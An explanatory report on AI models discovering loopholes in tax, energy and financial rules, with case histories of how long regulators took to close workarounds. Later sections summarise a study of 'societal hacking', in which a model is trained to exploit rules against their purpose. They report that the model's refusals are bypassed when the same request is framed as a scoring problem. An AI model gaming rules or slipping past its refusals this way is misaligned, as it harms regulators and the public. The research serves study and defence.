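These percentages fit a set of nine puzzles, each of which every model attempted 10 or 30 times. Gemini would then have succeeded in 9 of 90 attempts. If those attempts had been independent, the margin would have been about 6 points. The study's larger margin suggests that the successes came from only a few of the puzzles, so the study provides little evidence about which model is best.

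The test was easier than real legal research in one way, because the lawyers had shortened the laws to fit the models' limits. But it was also stricter, because a model would have scored nothing for finding a genuine flaw other than the planted one. Sadler and Sherburn expect human experts to do much better, but they tested only models.

The models that wrote tax schemes succeeded more often, possibly because they had a goal and only the relevant legal texts. A firm's situation is closer to the tax test because it usually knows what it wants, but it doesn't know in advance which provisions to read.

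### Translating law into code

Another approach is to turn the law into a program and let a computer search it for loopholes. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) did this for the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich. They translated rules from about a dozen legal sources into Prolog, a programming language in which a user states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows.

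In one simulation, an American company owns a patent and can set up subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer it. The company earns fixed revenues of $1.13 billion across the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland, and can use Bermuda as a tax haven. The program tries many sequences of these moves and calculates the profit after tax for each.

When the researchers ranked the plans by after-tax profit, the profits fell in steep steps. Without loopholes, they should have been about equal, because every plan that earns money in all four countries has the same revenue. The most profitable plans relied on Dutch tax provisions about payments to places such as Bermuda. A second program looked for a structure that those plans shared and found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the others. About 83 percent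 of the plans with this structure were high-profit.

This method largely solves the problem of checking, because the program calculates the tax on each plan. But the result is only as accurate as the code, and the researchers say their main bottleneck is translating law into code. A person has to read each provision, choose one interpretation and code it so that it works with all the other provisions. For example, the simulation needs a rule for where a company is resident. Residence traditionally depends on where the managers are in Britain and on where the company operates in continental Europe, and the Irish part of the scheme relies on this difference.

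Errors in the code are especially harmful because the program searches for the plans with the lowest tax. If the programmer forgets one condition on a deduction, the most profitable plans will tend to use that deduction, and the program will report a loophole that doesn't exist. An error that makes the code too strict can hide a real loophole. The researchers also chose the laws and the possible moves with a known scheme in mind. Searching the whole tax code for unknown schemes would require translating far more of it into software.

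Language models could take over the translation. Fratrič and colleagues tried this with short descriptions, such as the three conditions for a deduction, and found that even larger models were not reliable enough. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o detected a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods. The paper recommends using language models to translate the law and conventional logic programs to check it.

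Models were still unreliable at translating law into code in the spring of 2026. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave models about 6,100 tokens of tax law, roughly the length of a long article, and a short description of a family's circumstances. On 35 cases chosen for their difficulty, the best result was 44.4 percent correct to within a dollar, which OpenAI's o3 achieved by writing a Prolog program without seeing examples. It scored 15.2 percent when given examples and 33.5 percent when it answered directly. The newer GPT-5.2 never scored above 27.6 percent on these cases. Many of the wrong programs ran without an error message, so a firm or agency that used one to search for loopholes might not notice the mistake.

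### Newer tests of legal reasoning

*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, September 2026) reported much better results on cases from the same family of tax problems. GPT-5 mini's answers were within 10 percent of the correct tax in 97 percent of 91 cases, and three other models that reason step by step scored between 89 and 93 percent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered without reasoning step by step in the test's default settings, scored 30 and 18 percent.

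The cases were easier than those Dou and colleagues selected, and the scoring was more generous. A 10 percent tolerance is also too wide for tax planning. On a $10 million tax bill, it allows a $1 million error, which could be more than a scheme saves.

Sadowski and Chudziak then added contradictions to some of the cases. In one case, a couple filed their tax returns both jointly and separately. The researchers told the models to give no answer when the facts didn't settle the question, but the four strongest models still returned a number in at least 85 percent of these cases, usually the answer to the original case. When the researchers asked the same models only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models identified 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions.

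A developer can therefore catch many errors by asking a model to check its input in a separate step, which costs little. This check would help with schemes that rest on inconsistent facts, but judging a scheme's legal merits is harder. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked their models directly whether schemes were viable, the reasoning models accepted between a third and just over half of the ones that couldn't work.

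None of these studies tested Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, the models behind much of the recent concern about AI and software flaws. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published the final version of their paper in March 2026, but the models that wrote their 72 schemes date from 2024. No one had trained those models specifically to exploit rules, as researchers did in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Blair-Stanek and colleagues' results are best read as a lower bound on what models can propose today, at least when someone has already selected the relevant law.

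### How checking sets the pace

If experts have to check every scheme, the number of workable schemes a firm finds depends on how many candidates the experts can check. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe the checking as exceptionally expensive but don't say how long each scheme takes. Suppose it takes nine hours, the least time they needed to reconstruct and verify a known scheme. The table shows how many tax lawyers, each working 1,800 hours a year, a firm would need to find 400 workable schemes a year.

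| Share of candidates that work | Expert hours per workable scheme | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 36 | 8 |
| 10 percent | 90 | 20 |
| 1 percent | 900 | 200 |

At the success rate in the experiment, checking would hardly slow a large firm down. Eight lawyers is a small team, and 36 hours at $1,000 an hour comes to $36,000 per workable scheme, which is little for a client who hopes to save millions. But if only 1 percent of candidates work, as might happen when nobody selects the relevant law first, the cost would rise to $900,000 per workable scheme.

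A model could reduce the expert time needed by filtering the candidates. If it accepted 35 of every 36 workable schemes and 12 of every 36 bad ones, as o3 did, the expert time per workable scheme would fall from 36 hours to about 18 in the first row and from 900 hours to about 315 in the last. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers had edited the altered schemes to make their failure obvious. Still, a filter that makes many mistakes can be useful when most candidates are bad.

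An agency that wanted to close loopholes would face the same work as a firm looking for them, but it would want to find most of the schemes that firms might use, while a firm can stop after a few good ones and may be satisfied with one that is merely viable. However, the agency could clarify a rule whenever a scheme looked plausible, without doing the legal analysis needed to prove that the scheme would succeed in court.

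Checking whether a loophole works can be much quicker for smart contracts than for tax law, because a program can test an exploit by running it on a copy of the blockchain. The results on tax law may therefore be weak evidence of how fast AI agents could find working exploits in markets that run on software.

### Search time and use in practice

None of the three 2025 studies measured how long a search takes. The closest figures are the test costs that Sadler and Sherburn list. Assuming there were nine puzzles, o3 made 90 attempts for $24 (about 27 cents each), and Claude Opus 4 made 90 for $93 (about a dollar each). At those prices, each attempt probably took minutes at most. If so, a firm running many attempts at once could plausibly produce thousands of candidate loopholes in a few hours.

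By the same figures, a correct answer from o3 would have cost about $4, since it would have succeeded 6 times in 90. But the scoring program already knew the right answers. Someone searching a real law would have had to pick the 6 good answers out of 90 without that help. It is therefore reasonable to claim that AI can find unchecked candidates in hours, but these experiments don't support the same claim about loopholes that a firm could safely use.

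Companies that sell AI tools to tax advisers make bolder claims. An advertisement on TaxProf Blog for Blue J, a research tool, offers "hours of research in seconds". This is marketing, and it covers only looking up the law, which is one part of designing a scheme.

Tax authorities use AI mostly for work other than finding loopholes. According to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), the IRS had 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and 77 of the 126 were still in development. The agency uses machine learning to score tax returns for risk when it chooses which to audit, according to a PwC tax specialist cited by Shaw, an editor at Checkpoint News. Money adds that the tool learned from past audits and that a person reviews the results before the agency decides. IRS staff can also use a model to write first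 drafts of audit reports and document requests, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*.

A system trained on past audits recognises familiar kinds of avoidance well, but a new scheme may not resemble any of them. Finding the gap in the law before taxpayers use it would require the kind of search that Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested. They gave the IRS all 36 schemes in full but published only five, partly so that they can test future models on schemes that are not in the training data. The IRS could run such tests itself, and may already do so, since 65 of its 126 uses of AI were either too sensitive to list publicly or exempt as research.

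## How long workarounds and repairs have taken

A model can probably propose a tax scheme in minutes, while Congress needed most of a decade to respond to money market funds. Most cases with known dates fall between those extremes. This table gives the avoidance lag and the response lag for seven cases.

| Rule and workaround | Avoidance lag | Response lag | Longest stage of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
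| Regulation Q and money market funds | Close to 40 years, or about 5 from when the ceilings began to bind | 8 to 10 years | Deciding |
| US deductions for giving up land rights, and syndicated easements | Unclear | At least 12 years, to December 2022 | Deciding |
| Australia's half-hourly electricity prices and late rebidding | Unclear | At least 5 years 10 months, to October 2021 | Bringing into force |
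| US chip export limits and Nvidia's A800 | Under 3 weeks | About 12 months, to late 2023 | Deciding and drafting |
| Revised chip limits and Nvidia's H20 | A few months | About a year, to April 2025 | Deciding |
| California's cost guarantee for power plants and JPMorgan's first strategy | 17 months | 6½ months, to March 2011 | Probably noticing |
| British corporation tax and a bank's debt buyback | Unclear | Under 3 months, then backdated | Deciding |

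The table covers workarounds that moved a lot of money and that officials eventually closed, because those are the ones people write about. It leaves out gaps that nobody noticed or repaired, so the typical response lag is probably longer than it suggests.

### Ordinary American rule-making

Official measurements are scarce because agencies rarely record how long their rules take. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 important rules from four agencies, from the start of work to the final text. The rules took about four years on average, and the longest took nearly 14. People who think regulators can't keep up often give a shorter figure, 18 to 24 months, for a new SEC rule.

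The four SEC rules in the sample were much quicker, taking 8 to 22 months. They averaged about 15 months, split almost equally between the work before and after the SEC published a proposal. Four rules from 2006 to 2008 can't establish what is normal today, but they suggest that 18 to 24 months is a little too long an estimate for a routine SEC rule.

Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation, found that an economically significant rule takes about 2.5 years, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median at 401 days and argues that a few very slow rules make rulemaking look slower than it usually is.

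| Measurement | When the clock starts | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 16 rules | When work on the rule begins | About 4 years on average |
| GAO, the 4 SEC rules only | When work on the rule begins | About 15 months on average |
| Legal Planet, reporting Public Citizen | When the rule first appears on the government's agenda | About 2.5 years on average |
| Cato Institute | When the agency publishes its first notice | 401 days at the median |

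Much of the difference between the estimates probably comes from when they start counting and which rules they cover. The Cato figure leaves out the work before the first notice, which in most of GAO's cases took at least as long as everything after it. Public Citizen's figure covers only rules with large economic effects.

Consultation takes a fairly small part of this time. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Observations on the SEC's Rulemaking Process* (2025) reviewed rules from 2018 to 2022 and found comment periods of 30 to 92 days. The SEC also posted proposals on its website an average of about 28 days before formal publication, which gave firms extra time to read them. Some staff told the auditors that they had too little time and data for their economic analysis, so a faster process might have produced worse rules.

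Some agencies also ask for comments before writing a proposal. In Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, economically significant rules with this extra round took 4.4 years, about twice as long as those without it. But Legal Planet points out that agencies may add the round because a rule is already complicated or contentious.

### Australia's half-hourly electricity prices

Australia's national electricity market set a new price every five minutes but paid generators the average over half an hour. If the price was $12,000 per megawatt-hour for the first five minutes and $50 for the other 25, the average was about $2,042, so a generator that started up after the spike still earned $2,042 per megawatt-hour for power worth $50. Generators could also cause the spike. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules, describes "strategic late rebidding",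 in which generators withdrew capacity to influence the price.

In the market's first years, its operator worked on a partial fix for the mismatch but concluded that the costs outweighed the benefits, according to the Australian Energy Council (2021), an industry group. The mismatch lasted for two more decades.

The zinc refiner Sun Metals asked for a change to five-minute settlement on December 4, 2015, according to WattClarity's *AEMC released Final Determination on Five Minute Settlement on 28th November 2017* (2021). The AEMC opened its consultation in May 2016 and extended its deadline three times, first because the issue was complex, then to consult further, and finally to consider the submissions it had received. It made the final rule on November 28, 2017, after 112 submissions and more than 100 meetings. The rule was due to start in July 2021, but the AEMC postponed it to October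 because of COVID-19.

Deciding on and drafting the rule took about two of the nearly six years, and bringing it into force took almost four. Companies had to replace meters and rebuild computer systems, and many held financial contracts based on half-hourly prices. The commission considered three years and seven months the shortest workable transition. AI might now shorten the software work, but people would still have to install the meters, and companies would still hold contracts based on the old prices.

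### Chips redesigned to fit the limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. By November 7, 17 days after the limits took effect, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Nvidia had a head start because officials had warned it in August that its chips would need licences.

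On October 17, 2023, officials announced a repair that dropped the test for data rate and added one for performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20. It had much less computing power but fast memory, which is useful for running trained AI models.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits she would control it "the very next day". The government did not tell Nvidia that its H20 chip needed a licence until April 2025, roughly a year after sales began. It reversed that decision in July.

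Officials took a year because they had to decide how much trade with China to allow, and the reversal suggests that the government had not settled the question even after it acted. They did not have to consult the public first, because export controls are exempt from the usual notice and comment. They can also impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, with immediate effect, as they did with the H20.

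### JPMorgan's strategies in California

California's grid operator holds an auction for the next day's electricity. A power plant can't run below a certain minimum output, so owners stated a price for that minimum. Starting on April 1, 2009, the operator guaranteed the owner of any plant it chose at least the stated price, even when the market paid less.

JPMorgan controlled some old gas plants in California that usually cost more to run than the market paid for their electricity. On September 8, 2010, it began a new bidding strategy at two of them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States, describes the strategy in detail in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013).

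1. JPMorgan priced one plant's minimum output of 91 megawatts at $8,199 an hour, about $90 per megawatt-hour. This was twice the estimated cost and the most the rules allowed.
2. For output above the minimum, up to about 225 megawatts, it bid minus $30, which meant offering to pay the operator to take the power.
3. At full output the plant therefore seemed to cost $8,199 minus $4,020, or less than $19 per megawatt-hour. Market prices averaged $30 to $35, so the auction software often selected the plant.
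4. The next day JPMorgan bought back the extra output, and the plant ran at its minimum.
5. Because of a flaw in the formula for the guarantee, the operator paid the full $90 for the minimum output as well as market revenue for the same power.

Over six months the two plants earned $21.9 million in the market and cost $29.5 million to run. Guarantee payments of $34.6 million turned that loss into a profit of $27 million.

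Before JPMorgan used the strategy, Southern California Edison, which buys power, had complained that the formula overpaid generators. FERC's *Order Conditionally Granting Petition for Declaratory Order* (2013) records that it had done so by July 2010. The operator replied that the complaint concerned existing rules, which were not part of the case under discussion.

The operator proposed a repair on March 25, 2011. A change like this normally needs 60 days' notice, but FERC can waive that requirement, and on May 4 it approved the repair with effect from March 26. The legal process therefore gave JPMorgan hardly any extra time to use the strategy. Most of the 6½ months passed before the operator filed anything, although the orders don't show exactly when its staff understood what was happening.

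Nineteen days after the repair took effect, on April 14, JPMorgan began another strategy. It sold the operator a standby service that a plant can provide only when it runs well above its minimum. Then it asked $999 per megawatt-hour for the plant's energy on the day itself, so the software turned the plant down to the minimum. Dispatchers had to order it back up by hand, at $999 per megawatt-hour. In another strategy that began that month, JPMorgan charged $999 per megawatt-hour for the two hours after midnight, when a plant chosen for the late evening was still winding down and the market price was about $12.

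These strategies exploited other provisions, so a faster repair of the first flaw would not have stopped them. By November 2012, FERC had counted 12 strategies in California and the Midwest, ten of which began after its investigators had started work. The grid operators responded with four emergency filings and asked for quick action on a fifth.

Each day, JPMorgan's traders also learned which bids the market software had accepted and at what price. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that by testing bids and checking the results, the traders could usually predict what the software would do. An AI agent with the same feedback could run such tests on many plants at once.

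Existing safeguards stopped some of the strategies without a new rule. In the Midwest, an operator manually overrode a set of bids that would have brought JPMorgan $2.5 million for $123,000 of gas. The Midwest system denied top-up payments under another strategy, and JPMorgan lost $139,000 that day. In 2012, according to the grid operator, the California ISO, existing rules blocked payment of $227 million in excess costs, almost all of it linked to JPMorgan's plants.

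*FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, notes that JPMorgan's bids appeared to follow the rules as written. FERC's staff nevertheless concluded that the company had broken a general ban on market manipulation. JPMorgan neither admitted nor denied this, but in July 2013 it agreed to give up $125 million and pay a penalty of $285 million. With those figures, and assuming that finding the loophole costs nothing, a scheme stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught passes about 30 percent.

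FERC also let the operator recalculate past payments back to April 2009, worth about $52 million across all generators. It could do so because the official tariff had always required the operator to count all of a plant's revenue, and the flawed formula was only in a manual. JPMorgan had objected that outside auditors had approved the formula. FERC's *Order Conditionally Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2013) accepted more fundamental changes to the guarantee later, in December.

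### A recent case with automated trading

There does not yet seem to be a well-documented case of an AI agent finding a gap in a financial rule and using it before officials could react. One of the closest recent cases involves Jane Street, a firm that relies heavily on automated trading. In July 2025, India's securities regulator accused the firm of manipulating a stock index between January 2023 and March 2025.

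The regulator said that on days when index options expired, the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, pushing the index up, while holding much larger options positions that gained when the index later fell. The regulator barred the firm temporarily and ordered it to set aside about 48 billion rupees (roughly $565 million). Jane Street denied manipulation, described the trades as ordinary arbitrage and appealed.

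The alleged trades took hours, and the regulator issued its order about two and a half years after the first of them. The case doesn't show that software invented the strategy. The dispute is about a ban on manipulation that already existed, so the regulator didn't need a new rule.

### British tax schemes and same-day announcements

Britain has shortened the time it takes to discover tax avoidance schemes and to close them. Under the 2004 disclosure regime, a promoter generally has to report a new scheme within five working days of offering it. Ministers can then announce in Parliament that they will close the scheme and apply the change from that day, with the legislation following months later.

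In February 2012 the Treasury announced it would close two schemes that a bank had disclosed, and the press identified the bank as Barclays. In one of them, the bank tried to avoid tax on the profit from buying back its own debt for less than it owed. The government backdated the closure of that scheme to December 1, 2011, and said its action secured more than £500 million in tax. The Finance Act containing the change did not become law until July 2012.

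In December 2004 ministers had gone further, warning that they would close any future scheme for disguising pay, from the date of the warning if necessary. In 2006 Parliament acted on that warning and canceled arrangements involving share options back to December 2, 2004. The change therefore covered share option schemes that employers invented in 2005, after the warning.

The regime closed schemes faster than officials could deal with the people who had already used them. The National Audit Office reported in November 2012 that promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years. It also counted about 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes. Officials had to pursue most of those taxpayers under the old law, which meant arguing about whether the scheme had worked.

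The British method also relies on a government that can usually get a tax bill through Parliament. An American president can't make the same promise, because Congress might reject the bill. The retroactive amendment in the *Carlton* case worked because Congress was willing to pass it.

### Emergency powers

On September 18, 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC banned short selling in 799 financial companies. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The order took effect immediately, without notice and comment. Short selling was legal, so the ban did not repair a loophole, but it shows how quickly the agency could act.

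Congress had given the SEC this power for emergencies. An order could last ten business days, or up to 30 calendar days in total if the SEC extended it. Officials amended the ban within three days, partly because options market makers needed to sell shares short to protect themselves. The ban ended on October 8. Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC, later said that the costs seemed to outweigh the benefits and that the agency would not do it again.

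Other agencies can skip the comment period if they have "good cause", meaning that consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), executive agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules, about 11 percent, without first publishing a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Of those 128, 55 responded to COVID-19. Agencies issued 116 of the 128 as interim rules and cited good cause for 82 of them, and none came from the SEC.

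An agency closing a loophole could argue for skipping the proposal stage because advance notice would prompt firms to exploit the loophole before it closed. American courts have accepted a similar argument about price controls, since sellers would raise prices as soon as they heard a freeze was coming. But courts read this exception narrowly, and a fix that fails in court may leave the loophole open again.

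### The American tax notices of 2022

The Internal Revenue Service could respond quickly to a type of tax scheme by publishing a notice that named it, without asking for comments first. Taxpayers and advisers then had to report their use of the scheme or face penalties. The notice did not ban the scheme, but it helped the IRS find the people using it.

In March 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against this practice in *Mann Construction v. United States*. The IRS had penalised a Michigan company and its owners for failing to report a trust that bought life insurance, as a 2007 notice required. The court held that the IRS should have consulted the public before issuing the notice, because it created a new legal duty backed by penalties and Congress had not clearly exempted the agency. Later that month a court in Tennessee set aside a 2016 notice on small insurance companies that businesses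 used to reduce tax.

The US Tax Court followed in November with *Green Valley Investors v. Commissioner*. The case concerned syndicated conservation easements, in which investors buy land together, give up the right to develop it and claim a charitable deduction. Promoters often used inflated valuations so that investors could deduct more than 2.5 times what they had paid. The IRS notice, published in December 2016, covered deals going back to 2010.

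Congress largely closed the scheme in December 2022 by limiting the deduction. The IRS proposed a replacement for its reporting rule the same month and finished it in October 2024, after 22 months. If it had used the full procedure from the start and taken equally long, it would have had a secure rule by October 2018. The notice did bring in reports in the meantime, but it left the IRS open to a legal challenge for almost six years.

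Under the decisions, the IRS can still quickly explain how existing law applies, as it did when taxpayers tried to prepay their 2018 property taxes. The procedure matters when an agency creates a new duty, as many loophole repairs do.

### Technical delays and deliberate ones

Some of these delays come from slow work, such as replacing Australia's meters, spotting JPMorgan's profits in market data or writing an economic analysis. AI could plausibly shorten much of this work. Other delays are safeguards. Comment periods let people point out mistakes, and waiting periods after publication give firms time to comply. Similarly, California's market monitor has to stop its own inquiry once it refers a suspected violation to FERC, which protects the firm from two investigations at once (FERC, 2012).

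The safeguards alone, a comment period and a wait before the rule takes effect, would take about two or three months for an ordinary American rule. The shortest comment period in the SEC audit was 30 days, and a rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major one. The four SEC rules that GAO traced took about 15 months before that final wait began. So if AI did all the drafting and analysis instantly, and the commissioners agreed at once, the process might take a fifth as long. That would still be much longer than the 19 days between the Californian repair and JPMorgan's next strategy.

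Most of the longest delays in the table do not protect anyone's right to be heard, and faster software would not remove them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Closing the "RegLag" Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation* lists political resistance, missing legal authority, and competition between regulators among the reasons that officials respond late. These reasons explain most of the delay over money market funds and much of the delay over chips.

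The shortest lawful response comes on the same day officials decide to act, as with the SEC's short-selling order and the British announcements. Counting from the first use of a workaround, the quickest repair in the table took just under three months, and it was quick partly because the bank had reported its own scheme. The Midwest operator stopped JPMorgan's bids sooner, before the money went out, by overriding a payment without changing any rule. In each of these cases, officials used a power or convention that already existed.

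## Experiments in which rules are repaired as they are exploited

California's grid operator took six and a half months to block JPMorgan's first bidding strategy, and the bank began another 19 days later. Hardly any real regulator repairs its rules on the first day of an exploit, so researchers need simulations to study what would happen if one did. In a simulation, a program can write a new rule as soon as it detects an exploit and apply it to the next attempt.

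Liu and colleagues built such a simulation for *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026). They started from reward hacking, in which an AI model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They argue that a regulation resembles a scoring system because it defines measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but often leaves part of its purpose unstated. They use the term "societal hacking" for a trained model finding strategies that comply with a social rule but defeat its purpose.

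### Real rules with their repairs removed

The researchers built 72 settings, each with a role to play, a list of rules and a scoring system. Thirty-two use real rules as they stood before their known loopholes were closed, on subjects such as drug patents, bankruptcy, federal procurement, airline tickets and the salary cap in American professional basketball. The researchers hid the later repairs from the model and used them as an answer key.

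One of these settings concerns American insider trading. Since 2000, company executives have been able to defend a sale of their shares by showing that they scheduled it in advance. The rule originally set no minimum wait, so an executive who expected bad results could write a plan and sell soon afterwards. In December 2022 the SEC adopted a waiting period of at least 90 days for directors and officers. A model that proposes selling soon after writing a plan has found the loophole, however it words the proposal.

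The other 40 settings are invented. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote 20 of them from a human example, building each around one or two known types of loophole, such as a per-person quota that people can evade by opening several accounts. People then checked them. GPT-5.1 made the other 20 by moving the same settings into fictional worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, without changing the rewards or the rules, so a model can't solve these by recognising a familiar institution.

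The researchers used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that adjusts a model toward outputs that earned a higher score. The model in the main experiment was a version of Qwen3, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each training step had the same parts:

1. Qwen3 reads the role, the scoring system and the current rules, and writes six strategies.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions each strategy involves and what happens as a result.
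3. Gemini calculates the score.
4. Training adjusts Qwen3 toward the strategies that scored well.
5. When a strategy succeeds by exploiting a loophole, Gemini writes a repair, which joins the rules for the next step.

A normal run lasted ten steps, so Qwen3 had 60 attempts at each setting. It was instructed to earn points within the rules and was not asked to look for loopholes.

### What the search found

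In the historical settings, Qwen3 exploited the gaps that 61.25 percent of the real repairs later closed. About nine in ten of its strategies matched a real repair (90.85 percent precision).

In the airline setting, the model earned points for reaching its destination cheaply. One strategy used hidden-city tickets, in which a traveller books a longer but cheaper trip with a stopover at the real destination and skips the last flight. The strategy also included taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final airport, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. This single strategy matched nine of the ten repairs that airlines had made.

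Training seems to have added less than the paper's title suggests. Liu and colleagues also tried methods that leave the model unchanged. One prompts the model for many strategies without feedback, another prompts it repeatedly while the rules change, and a third, evolutionary search, combines and alters the best strategies so far. The table shows how many of the planted loopholes each method found in the invented settings.

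| Method | Realistic invented settings | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling without feedback | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting as the rules change | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 52% | 52% |

Repeated sampling did better than training in the fictional worlds. Training did better in the realistic settings, but evolutionary search matched training there. Even in the historical settings, repeated sampling covered about 87 percent of the trained model's strategies. A firm may therefore be able to search a rulebook this way by asking an existing model many times, without training one.

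This does not seem to need a large model either. Liu and colleagues trained four other models, and each rediscovered between 46 and 52 percent of the historical repairs. The best of the four was among the smallest, with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a size that can run on a good laptop.

An AI judge labeled the trained model's historical strategies. Half of the labels were for threshold evasion, such as staying just under a limit, and a quarter were for getting around a procedure. Only 3 percent were for moving an activity to a more lenient jurisdiction, although this is one of the main forms of regulatory arbitrage in finance. Threshold evasion probably dominates because the simulator can easily check thresholds, so the model reliably earns points for it. Real firms that want a scheme to hold up in an audit might prefer it for a similar reason.

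### Repair at every step

The response lag in this simulation was close to zero because Gemini detected an exploit, decided to act, drafted a repair and put it into force between one step and the next. To test whether the search would eventually stop finding new exploits, the researchers extended five historical settings from 10 steps to 100.

| Setting | Loopholes found | Repairs in force at the end | Step with the best score |
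|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 |
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 |

Loopholes kept accumulating through all 100 steps, even though almost every one led to a repair. This supports the view that faster repair alone will not end the search for loopholes. The result is also relevant to the open question of how many loopholes a body of rules contains. The number found differed by a factor of five across the five settings, each of which Liu and colleagues took from a single, narrow area of rules.

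Quick repair looks better when judged by the scores. In the airline and credit card settings, the best strategy came at the beginning, before the repairs had built up. In four of the five settings, scores peaked early and then declined. The pass rate, apparently the share of attempts that still succeeded, was zero at the last step in four settings. So the later loopholes were numerous but mostly worth little. A regulator who cares about money lost would count that as progress. It also fits Schneier's expectation that the greatest danger lies in old rules that nobody has searched this way.

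However, many of the low-scoring strategies still used the original trick. In the drug patent and credit card settings, the model kept the structure of an exploit and reworded it to fit the new rule. Liu and colleagues explain that many repairs addressed the visible sign that had earned the points but left the mechanism unchanged.

In an invented example, a card company pays a bonus to anyone who spends $3,000 in three months, and some customers buy gift cards and use them to pay the bill. The company stops counting gift cards toward the bonus, so customers switch to prepaid travel cards, and then to money orders. The company could keep adding items to the list, or it could pay the bonus only on purchases that customers can't turn back into cash. The second repair takes longer to design because someone has to work out why the scheme is profitable. The American chip controls had a similar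 problem, since Nvidia designed new chips around each set of limits.

Another AI model graded Gemini's repairs on whether they closed the loophole, whether they restricted legitimate behaviour and whether an institution could enforce them. The repairs were enforceable and narrowly targeted, but they closed the wider family of exploits only moderately well. Deciding how broad a repair should be is partly a trade-off between burdening honest businesses and leaving related exploits open.

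Also, Google built Gemini 3 Flash for speed and low cost, and a stronger model or an experienced lawyer might have written better repairs. The experiment shows that repairs from a fast, low-cost model often fail, but it doesn't show how well the best available repairs would have held.

In a further test, the researchers pooled the strategies from all their methods and, in each of five rounds, closed whichever loophole was then the most common. Many strategies from evolutionary search looked different but stopped working once a few shared repairs were in place. The trained model's strategies kept working much longer. An agency facing 400 reported schemes might therefore find that they exploit far fewer gaps, though closing those gaps would help least against schemes from a trained model.

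### Refusals, self-review and penalties

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but in tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3's refusals seem to have depended more on the wording of the request than on what the requested strategy would do. The model often refused when asked directly to game a system, but almost never when given the same settings as a scoring problem, because nothing in that request looked harmful. It also refused direct requests far more often in the realistic invented settings than in the fictional worlds, though both contained the same loopholes.

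Asking the model to review its own strategies worked somewhat better, but the model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes on average. It caught strategies that raised an obvious legal or ethical issue and tended to miss those that relied on an unclear procedure or on how several institutions interact, a category that includes schemes like the Double Irish.

The researchers also tried to discourage exploits during training in the insider trading, multinational tax and bankruptcy settings. Without any such measure, the model rediscovered 70 percent of the real repairs on average. The most effective measure made the model's outputs less varied and reduced that share to 57 percent. Others, such as limiting how far training could move the model from its starting point, hardly helped.

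Finally, they multiplied the points a strategy lost for bad outcomes, such as an account suspension, by up to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that fines fail to deter schemes, because a strategy that satisfies every written rule in the simulation may never trigger the penalty.

The settings had no judge who could reject a compliant scheme for defeating the rule's purpose, so the experiment doesn't test general anti-avoidance rules or the economic substance doctrine. Liu and colleagues say they did not study institutional safeguards such as expert review or monitoring after a rule takes effect.

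### Why the results may not carry over

The most obvious problem is that the models may be remembering loopholes and reforms rather than working them out. Hidden-city ticketing is famous, and a model trained on much of the internet has read about it. In the drug patent setting, Qwen3's first strategies led to a repair that matched a 2003 law, which stopped drug companies from delaying a cheaper rival with several automatic 30-month waits in a row. The next repairs restricted payments to rivals for staying out of the market, which the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later ones resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. Liu and colleagues see a tendency for the repairs to follow the real order of reform, but Qwen3 was released in 2025 and had very probably read about all of these reforms.

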